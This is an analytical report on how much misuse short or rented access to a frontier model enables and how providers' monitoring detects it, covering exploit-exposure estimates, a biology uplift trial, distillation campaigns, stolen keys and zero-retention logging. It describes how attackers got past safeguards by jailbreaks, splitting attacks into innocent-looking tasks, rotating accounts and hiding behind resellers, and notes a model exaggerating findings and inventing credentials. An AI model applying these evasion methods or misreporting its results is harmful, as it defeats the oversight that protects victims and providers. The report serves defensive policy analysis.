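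Free repairs to open-source software help such people more, because a patch protects anyone who installs it, wherever they live. In June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which more than 30 projects have joined, including Python and cURL. According to the news site TestingCatalog, the projects get subscriptions and credits, and Trail of Bits engineers check the findings, remove duplicates and write patches before maintainers see them. Maintainers then don't have to sort through many unconfirmed reports themselves.

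OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each flaw the agents exploited, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Few volunteers could pay that. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said the company now uses a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch open-source flaws for free. Fernholz notes that the company spent about $6 million on tokens for a single problem in fluid dynamics.

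The Linux scan also gives some reason to doubt that defenders mainly need more access. After ten days, 61 of the 948 exploitable flaws had patches in the main version of Linux, another 43 had patches awaiting inclusion, and 299 had been publicly reported and were under discussion. Johnson says all the flaws were reported and patched, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers unless he means that OpenAI had written a patch for each. If maintainers already have hundreds of serious flaws to fix, having more people search for flaws will mostly add to the backlog.

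OpenAI's agents produced 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. The company says the difficult part was establishing which were real and which ones maintainers should fix first, and working exploits helped with both. Daybreak Blue blocks most exploit development, so its members can find flaws but often cannot use the model to prove how serious they are.

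## What misuse can a short or rented period of access make possible?

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and closed it on 12 June. Because the company hosts the model, nobody could send it requests after that, but users kept everything it had already written for them. The danger of a short access window therefore depends on how much of the possible harm requires continued access to the model.

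### Help that ends and outputs that last

Some attackers need continuous access to a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote and rebuilt any detected malware until it evaded them again. Each detection used to give defenders time, because the attackers had to do this work by hand. If the operation lost access to the model, defenders would regain that time unless the attackers switched to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

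Even if a model's help stops when access ends, the damage can be permanent, because an attack may take only hours. Anthropic describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one, they started with a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Both attacks would fit into a three-day window, and closing the accounts afterwards would not bring the data back. The attackers also created new credentials for themselves inside victims' systems, so that they could return after the victims had changed the stolen ones.

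Other outputs stay useful without the model. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the analysis, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. The owners of those accounts, about 560 in total, may still have had the malware after the ban, and they could also sell it. Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold AI-generated ransomware, and the buyers did not need access to any model.

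Exploits also keep working after access ends, at least until somebody patches the flaw. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. The agents loaded the equipment's software into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code, and looked for weak points. They then wrote exploits, tested them on copies of the product in the group's own lab, and revised them until they worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group stored the finished exploits in a private collection, which it keeps even after a ban stops the search.

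The group also saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so it could resume its work from a new account or with another company's model. Users likewise keep any outputs they saved for distillation, and anything they learned about the safeguards, after their access ends. Someone who discovered in June which requests got past Fable 5's filters could have tried them again in July, although Anthropic had by then blocked the technique that Amazon reported.

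### Estimating the lasting exposure

A rough formula shows how the length of access affects the risk from exploits:

lasting exposure = accounts × runs per day × chance of a usable exploit × effective days of access × days until patched

The accounts are those that attackers control, and a run is one attempt to find and exploit a flaw. The effective days are the shorter of the access window and the time until the provider bans the account. The result is measured in exploit-days, where one exploit-day means that attackers hold one working exploit for an unpatched flaw for one day.

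In a hypothetical case, attackers have 10 accounts, make 20 runs a day with each, and get a working exploit from one run in 20, or 10 exploits a day. If each exploit works for 60 days before a patch arrives, each day of access adds 600 exploit-days. A three-day window then produces 1,800 exploit-days and a 30-day window produces 18,000. If the provider bans every account after one day, both windows produce 600, so a month of access with quick bans would be safer than three days without bans.

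The formula assumes that every day of access is equally productive, which can be false for several reasons. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all of its inputs are also invented.

| Assumption | 3-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, no bans | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Bans after one day, attackers do not return | 600 | 600 |
| Bans after one day, attackers return two days later | 600 | 6,000 |
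| Attackers need two days to get past the safeguards | 600 | 16,800 |
| Attackers make ten times as many runs in the short window | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Only 40 flaws are within the model's reach | about 1,300 | about 2,400 |

The third row matters because banned users often come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes a campaign called ScopeCreep, in which attackers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single session to improve their malware a little. A ban does little against someone who has already abandoned the account, so quick bans keep exposure low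 only if new accounts are hard to get.

A short access window limits misuse more when the model has safeguards, because attackers have to spend part of the window finding a way past them. AISI needed days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to longer tasks, and an attacker who needed as long would have lost much of a three-day window. This advantage disappears if somebody shares a working technique in advance, or if the provider closes the model and later reopens it with the same weakness.

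An attacker who knows that access will end soon can offset the time limit by choosing targets beforehand and running many agents in parallel. OpenAI's 12-hour scan of the Linux kernel shows how much work a well-funded user can fit into a short period. Few attackers could run a search of that size, but a state might.

The last row assumes that each success is equally likely to hit any of the 40 flaws. The attackers' 30 successes in three days would then uncover about 21 different flaws, and their 300 successes in 30 days would uncover practically all 40. Ten times as much access yields less than twice as many flaws because the attackers increasingly find flaws they have already found. Nobody knows how many flaws a model can really find. In software as large as Linux, attackers would probably not run out of new flaws for a long time.

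The formula also counts all exploits equally, although one that opens hospital servers is worth far more to a criminal than one that crashes a music player. It leaves out live help, so a three-hour theft adds nothing to the total, however much data the attackers take.

### Price, quotas and trial periods

A provider's rental terms change the inputs to this formula. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens that customers sent to Fable 5 and $50 for every million it produced, while Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125. Attackers who got past the filters could therefore buy more than twice as many runs for the same money.

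OpenAI's Linux scan cost about $1,280 per exploit. At that rate, the 30 exploits in the three-day example would cost about $38,000, and the 300 in the 30-day example about $384,000. Those sums would deter most amateurs but are less of an obstacle to organised crime. One Russian-speaking attacker in Anthropic's case studies sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in.

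Attackers can also use stolen API keys, leaving the keys' owners to pay. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A spending limit on each key would have helped more than a higher price, which would have cost the owners more without limiting the attackers, at least until someone noticed the charges.

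A quota limits the number of runs regardless of who pays. Shopifreaks' *Here’s why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a test by the news site Decrypt used up a $100 subscription's daily Fable 5 allowance in under nine minutes. Such a limit frustrates programmers, but it also restricts an attacker whose agents need to run overnight.

Long attacks use far more tokens than ordinary programming. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* cites an estimate by the consultancy Iternal that developers who are heavy users use 6 to 40 million tokens a month. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, as many as the heaviest of these developers would use in two and a half months. At Fable 5's list price, 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000, depending on how many of them the model produced.

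A quota based on normal programming use would therefore slow such an attack severely. It would also lower the chance of success, since extra tokens helped Mythos Preview in that test. Attackers could respond by spreading the work over more accounts. This would make the attack harder to coordinate, but groups that already split their work among many agents would probably manage it.

Anthropic changed its subscription terms for Fable 5 several times in a month. At launch, it included the model in its Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans at no extra cost until 22 June, after which subscribers were to pay for it with usage credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when the model returned on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 12 July.

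Including the model in existing plans lets more accounts use it and makes each extra run free until the allowance is gone. With usage credits, users pay for every run. Anthropic attributed the staged arrangement to its limited computing capacity, not to the danger of misuse. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, so an attacker could have avoided the subscription limits by buying tokens.

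A trial period limits access much less than it seems to, because one person can open many accounts. If a provider offers new customers a seven-day trial all year, somebody with 29 accounts could use them one after another and have access for 203 days. This would not work if access ended for everyone on the same date. Free trials also make it easier to open many accounts, because customers don't need a payment card unless the provider asks for one.

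None of these terms affects how long a flaw stays unpatched. The provider can shorten that period only by warning the software's maintainers, which it can do if it finds the exploit in its stored records.

### Why biology is different

A patch can end the danger from an exploit, but nothing comparable removes the knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily. For such knowledge, the last term of the formula has no limit, so multiplying by it makes little sense. A better measure is the chance that anyone obtains dangerous information during the window. If that chance were 1% a day, again an invented figure, it would be about 3% over three days and 26% over 30.

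But to produce a pathogen, someone who has the information must still obtain the materials, handle living cells and work out why an experiment failed. A model can help with that only while the person has access to it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such help achieves in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

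Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

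The models may still have helped. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have helped substantially, made no difference, or even hindered slightly.

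The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. Before it began, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. At the low rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence that the models did not enable most novices to do the work of a virologist, but the trial could easily have missed a benefit to the few who came close.

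The trial's models date from mid-2025. Most of the participants' time had passed before GPT-5 became available on 7 August, two weeks before the end, and the Claude models were mainly Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic writes that Opus 4 was well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. The trial may therefore understate how much the unfiltered model behind Fable 5 could help the same novices.

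For judging a short period of access, the time the work took is more informative than the difference between the groups. Very few people finished, even with a laboratory ready and 156 hours to use it, and nobody in their position could do the work in three days. But they could save a set of instructions in that time and follow it for months afterwards, which the trial did not test.

Two of its findings suggest that saved instructions would be a poor substitute. First, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice who follows a wrong instruction has to notice the mistake and ask again. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so this obstacle may already be smaller. Second, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

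Experts could benefit more from a short period of access, because they can judge an answer and carry it out without further help. Anthropic describes a customer of an unauthorised reseller who used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and covered the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistics. The stated aim was to learn which genes a virus needs to evade the immune system, and removing the gene in question weakens the virus. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers it describes intended harm, but notes that the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen a virus.

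Other expert work needs lasting access. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, partly to plan experiments and analyse data. Someone doing this kind of work cannot get all the help in advance, because their questions depend on results they do not have yet. Anthropic says its classifiers restricted this researcher to its weakest models, and it describes the help as mostly clerical.

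A short period of access limits novices more than experts. A provider that tests a biology model with a brief release should therefore worry mainly about people who already have a laboratory. Identity checks do not easily exclude them, since many work at legitimate institutions.

### Fable 5's three public days

Fable 5's first release was short but widely available. According to InfoQ (2026), the model was available the same day through Anthropic's API, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and other channels. Many accounts therefore probably had access from the start, although outsiders don't know how many belonged to attackers. The most important unknown in the formula is the chance of a usable exploit, which depends on how well the filters worked.

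Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger told Information Age that attackers can get past language models' safeguards just by asking politely a few times. But when security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried Fable 5 on realistic, multi-step exploitation work, he found that it passed every turn to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had said it would. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters.

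O'Reilly's result deserves more weight than Guillemet's prediction because it comes from a test of this model, though only by one person on the first day. If the filters held as well for everyone else, attackers got little from Fable 5 that they could not already get from Opus 4.8, and the three days of access added almost no risk, however many accounts there were.

The only broad evidence about actual misuse comes from Anthropic. Its threat intelligence team reviewed activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which includes the three days in June and the first two months after Fable 5's return. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model, and no other misuse except one attempt at distillation. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 after the safeguards spoiled its results. A China-linked group was reportedly suspected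 of using Amazon's technique, but no public evidence has confirmed this.

Finding nothing in the three days alone means little. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's earlier analysis amount to about two bans a day across all Claude models, or roughly six in three days. If one in five of those users had chosen Fable 5, Anthropic could expect to find one or two in three days, and would find none in more than a quarter of such periods by chance. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have banned other accounts that it did not include in the analysis.

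Anthropic keeps almost all records of exchanges for only 30 days, so those from 9 to 12 June would have been gone by 12 July unless somebody had flagged them. If a user obtained an exploit on 10 June and first used it in August, investigators could no longer search the June records to learn where it came from. An attacker who has not yet used the exploit would have left no trace outside those records.

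The two months after 1 July are more informative. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would ban about 130 accounts for cyber misuse in that time. If one in five had used Fable 5, finding none would be very unlikely. Either the monitoring missed those accounts or attackers preferred other models. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker, and the bird flu researcher also ended up using models with weaker safeguards.

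Still, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it chose the published cases because they were notable. The evidence is consistent with safeguards that made Fable 5 unattractive to attackers, but it is not enough to estimate how many exploits, if any, left Anthropic's servers in June.

### Arguments for and against a brief release

When Fable 5 launched, commentators mostly discussed whether to release the model at all and said much less about how long to keep it open. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued for wide access in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He said that a capability only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle", but that defenders can match the attackers' speed once everyone can use it on their own code.

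His argument is much stronger for a long release than for a short one. A defender has to search a whole system, check what the model finds, repair it and test the repair, and would like the model's help throughout. An attacker may need only one good exploit. When access ends after three days, the defender loses the model before the work is finished, while the attacker keeps the exploit. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that critics of the shutdown also saw a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, filling the gap.

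This is a reason to open a model only when the provider is fairly confident of keeping it open. It is a weaker reason to keep a model open after a serious failure. In the formula's invented example, each further day the model stays open adds 600 exploit-days, which closing it would prevent, though it would not undo the earlier ones. A provider could also close only the function that failed, so that defenders keep the model for their other work. Anthropic did roughly this when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier.

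A brief release can also serve as a test. Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of release, after an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. The results are consistent, because Anthropic considers Amazon's technique minor, but they suggest that ordinary use reveals problems that organised testing does not look for. A provider could learn much the same from a small release with tight quotas, with far less exposure than from a launch on every major cloud service in a day.

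Announcing the closing date in advance helps both defenders and attackers. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that companies need a predictable process for any government intervention. Defenders also benefit from predictability, because they can plan their work around a known date. Attackers can plan around it too, and have a strong incentive to use up their quotas before it arrives. Anthropic set such a date in June, when it told subscribers they had two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra cost. The model has had no closing date since July, so an attacker's effective days depend on how soon Anthropic notices the misuse.

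## Can monitoring find misuse in time?

A filter that checks each request separately can't detect misuse that develops over days or across accounts. Only offline monitoring can detect it, and that takes longer than many attacks do.

### From a request to a ban

Companies seldom publish how long each step of monitoring takes, so the times below are rough.

1. Recording happens at once. The provider stores the prompt and the answer, along with details such as the account, the network address and the time. Anthropic already kept the text from its consumer plans. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic extended this to business customers who had previously had zero data retention, if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
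2. Automated flagging takes seconds. The classifiers that block requests can also mark an account for later attention.
3. Grouping takes hours to weeks. Software links sessions and accounts that share payment methods, network addresses, timing or nearly identical prompts. It needs enough activity to reveal a pattern.
4. Human review takes hours to days. Investigators read the flagged exchanges and work out what the user was doing and whether anyone was harmed.
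5. Action can take effect immediately once somebody decides on it. The provider can warn a customer, restrict what the model answers, demand proof of identity or ban the account. Anthropic can demand identity verification automatically when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Reports to victims and authorities take longer, because investigators first have to establish what happened.

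In a three-day access window, only the automated steps are sure to finish before the window closes. A ten-day investigation would end at least a week after that. Its findings can still help the provider warn victims and improve the filters before reopening access.

Stored records also let investigators search past activity for things nobody was looking for at the time. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic could not have done this search if it had relied only on a filter that discards each exchange after scoring it.

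### An attack in harmless pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

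The operators posed as security testers and split their attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, too fast for a person to type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. Investigators could see both signs without finding any single request that was obviously criminal.

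Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. In its examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract a database. Attackers using an account that investigators had not yet found could have done both many times during those ten days.

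Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ran for days or months before detection. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, which may not have needed Claude. The low success rate doesn't prove that monitoring worked, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, which slowed the attackers down.

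A provider has to look at many requests together because a single request is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a malicious account as from an honest one. After one such request, the account is still almost certainly honest. The chance that it is malicious rises to about 0.6% after 10 requests, 25% after 20, and 72% after 25. If the 25 requests are split evenly across five accounts, the chance for each account is only 0.08% unless the provider links them.

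These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats each request as independent evidence. A user who has asked for one network scan is likely to ask for another, whatever the reason, so suspicion should grow more slowly than calculated. An honest security tester would also make many of the same requests as GTG-1002.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for signals that identify the most dangerous users. They studied the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. They classified each user's actions according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

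The score is the sum of these elements because a product would be zero whenever one of them was missing. If a user has built working malware but investigators know of no victim, a product of zero would hide the case while the provider could still prevent an attack.

The number of methods an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, yet several low-risk accounts used more. The type of work predicted the score better. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network) averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

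Monitoring should therefore focus mainly on signs that a model is acting inside someone's live network and linking the stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic says it is developing signals to detect this activity. But the study's scores depend partly on Anthropic's own judgements, and the study includes only accounts the company had already caught, so it cannot show which signals would expose the attackers Anthropic missed.

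Some fraud also can't be detected from any single exchange. In April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play, and that the model answered in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. An investigator had to know about the apps and how they made money to recognise the fraud.

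### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation needs a very large number of outputs, which should make it easier to detect than an attack that depends on one good exploit. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

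One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is an ordinary request on its own. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it used details attached to DeepSeek's requests to trace them to specific researchers at the company.

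Resellers make this grouping harder. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic published larger numbers in September. The table shows how many exchanges it attributed to each company, at minimum.

| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
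|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks of July was about 80 times its count for the whole campaign disclosed in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but if Anthropic's attributions are right, being caught and publicly accused did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot. The three companies named in February had not responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. Outside confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on chips, which would hinder its Chinese competitors.

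Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that rate, 151 million exchanges would take 50 days. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts during the campaign, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against all of them together.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller that reacted as quickly to a three-day release would have two days left to collect exchanges. At Alibaba's peak rate, it could collect almost 6 million in that time, more than a third of what all three companies had taken by February.

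Besides reducing the number of accounts, a provider can make the outputs less useful for training another model. For this reason, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. This protection works from the first request, so it suits a short access window better than any investigation does. Restricted access also seems to have helped, since by September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

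### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker using a stolen API key appears in the provider's records as the customer who owns the key. The French-speaking hacktivist described earlier, who attacked political organisations for a month, built a tool that found exposed keys in public software packages and rotated among them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The provider's best clue is a change in how a customer uses the model, which it can detect only if it has kept some record of that customer's normal use.

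Resold access creates the opposite difficulty, because one account may represent many people. The orthopoxvirus grant application described earlier came through an account that more than a dozen unrelated customers used to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic linked the account to a group it had already banned by noticing that both used the same intermediary servers. Banning such an account cuts off everyone who uses it, including any harmless customers, and the suspicious customer can still find another reseller.

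Some resellers don't sell real access. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap use of Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. When strangers then misused the stolen accounts, the victims appeared to be responsible.

Attackers have also tried to reach models before release. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system, took its keys, and then attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Even so, a human review team would struggle to keep up with someone attacking 30 companies in four days.

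### What one provider cannot see

OpenAI has published reports on misuse for more than two years. Its February 2026 report found that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform. OpenAI notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, so a model's developer sees only part of an operation.

Two influence campaigns in Anthropic's September report show that how early the company finds misuse depends heavily on which part of a campaign it can see. A French advertising agency used Claude to supply about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The sites shared servers, so investigators could connect them to one account, and Anthropic closed it before the sites had attracted much of an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily propaganda for a radio station. The station was already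 broadcasting it when Anthropic discovered him after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa.

Google can draw on evidence from victims because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines that evidence with what Google sees on its own model, Gemini. It describes the first zero-day exploit the group has identified that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says finding it may have prevented this. This form of monitoring works even when the attacker used another company's model or an open-weight one, but it can't find an exploit until the attacker has made it.

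In February Google (2026) had reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models through their outputs, and it had disabled accounts in response. At that time it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced groups usually linked to governments. Google's and Anthropic's reports together make it likely that distillation is a problem for the whole industry, whatever the exact numbers. Companies can help one another by sharing signs of distillation. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms confirmed some of its attributions.

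### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 8% of flags would be right. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 11 honest users for each attacker.

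Human review avoids most of these mistakes but takes time. At half an hour per flag, 1,090 flags need 545 hours, or nearly seven working days for a team of ten. A three-day access period would end before the team had reviewed half of them. The team can start with the most alarming cases, as Anthropic's risk scores are meant to allow, but GTG-1002 used methods similar to those of many medium-risk accounts.

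The problem is worse among people with verified access to security tools, because their normal work looks like an attack. Suppose a programme has 5,000 testers, of whom five are malicious, which is ten times the share of malicious accounts in the general population. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest testers, it flags about 250 of them and on average 4.5 malicious ones, so about 2% of the flags are right.

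For these users, the provider needs information that an honest tester has and an attacker lacks. The most useful is proof of permission to attack the target. In the last column below, a permission check clears 95% of the honest testers who were flagged and none of the attackers. All the inputs are invented.

| | All accounts | Verified testers | Verified testers, with permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
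| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Honest accounts flagged | about 1,000 | about 250 | about 12 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 2% | 26% |

With the check, about one flag in four is correct, and investigators have 17 cases to review instead of 254. The improvement depends on attackers being unable to fake permission, so a provider could not just take the customer's word, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. It could instead ask the target's owner to place a code on the system, as many web services do to confirm who controls a site. Every client of a testing firm would have to do this, but they could do it before the test started, so it would not delay the response to a flag.

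### Monitoring without reading the text

With human review, the provider's staff may read what a customer wrote. In December 2024, Anthropic described an early attempt to limit this with a tool called Clio. It had Claude summarise conversations, grouped similar summaries, and described each group without personal details. Analysts could then study how people used Claude without reading individual conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. Such a tool shows investigators where to look, but they must still identify the accounts before banning anyone.

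Many businesses want a stronger guarantee, so they ask for zero data retention. The provider's classifiers still check each request. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, so it can count how often a customer triggers them, but it cannot later read the requests or run a better classifier on them.

Misusers have taken advantage of this. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came from the platform mentioned earlier, which gave virologists covert access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. The classifier could block the request without stored text, and the block prompted the investigation. But after Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

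Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that June's 30-day retention rule was meant to catch stolen credentials and misuse spread across accounts.

Many customers accepted Anthropic's reasons for the data retention requirement but could not agree to it. Banks, law firms and drug companies have legal duties that restrict who may see some of their information. They would also have to revise their contracts and tell their own customers about every additional company that stores that information. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), these objections led Anthropic to drop the requirement.

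Competition may also have played a part. On 19 August OpenAI promised businesses that they could use its most advanced models without data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement to log data. Anthropic announced its change less than two weeks after OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The text of a customer's interactions stays on systems the customer controls, or on OpenAI's systems in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it appears. OpenAI can then decide whether to restrict the account. A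 customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the relevant text as part of an appeal.

In August OpenAI was testing the system with its first customers and planned to start the wider rollout in September. Its developer documentation now lists the system as a form of zero data retention. Zero retention also has an older exception, under which OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

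Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also leave the records in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, and Help Net Security points out that they must also find staff to handle the alerts.

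The customer is often best placed to judge whether a flag is right. A bank's security team can check within minutes whether a suspicious scan belongs to a test it ordered, while an outside investigator might need days. Having customers check flags would help most with stolen keys, because the owner knows at once which requests it did not make. Under OpenAI's system, the company's staff have to decide on enforcement without seeing the text. If only a small share of flags are right, they will either restrict many honest customers or wait for customers to explain.

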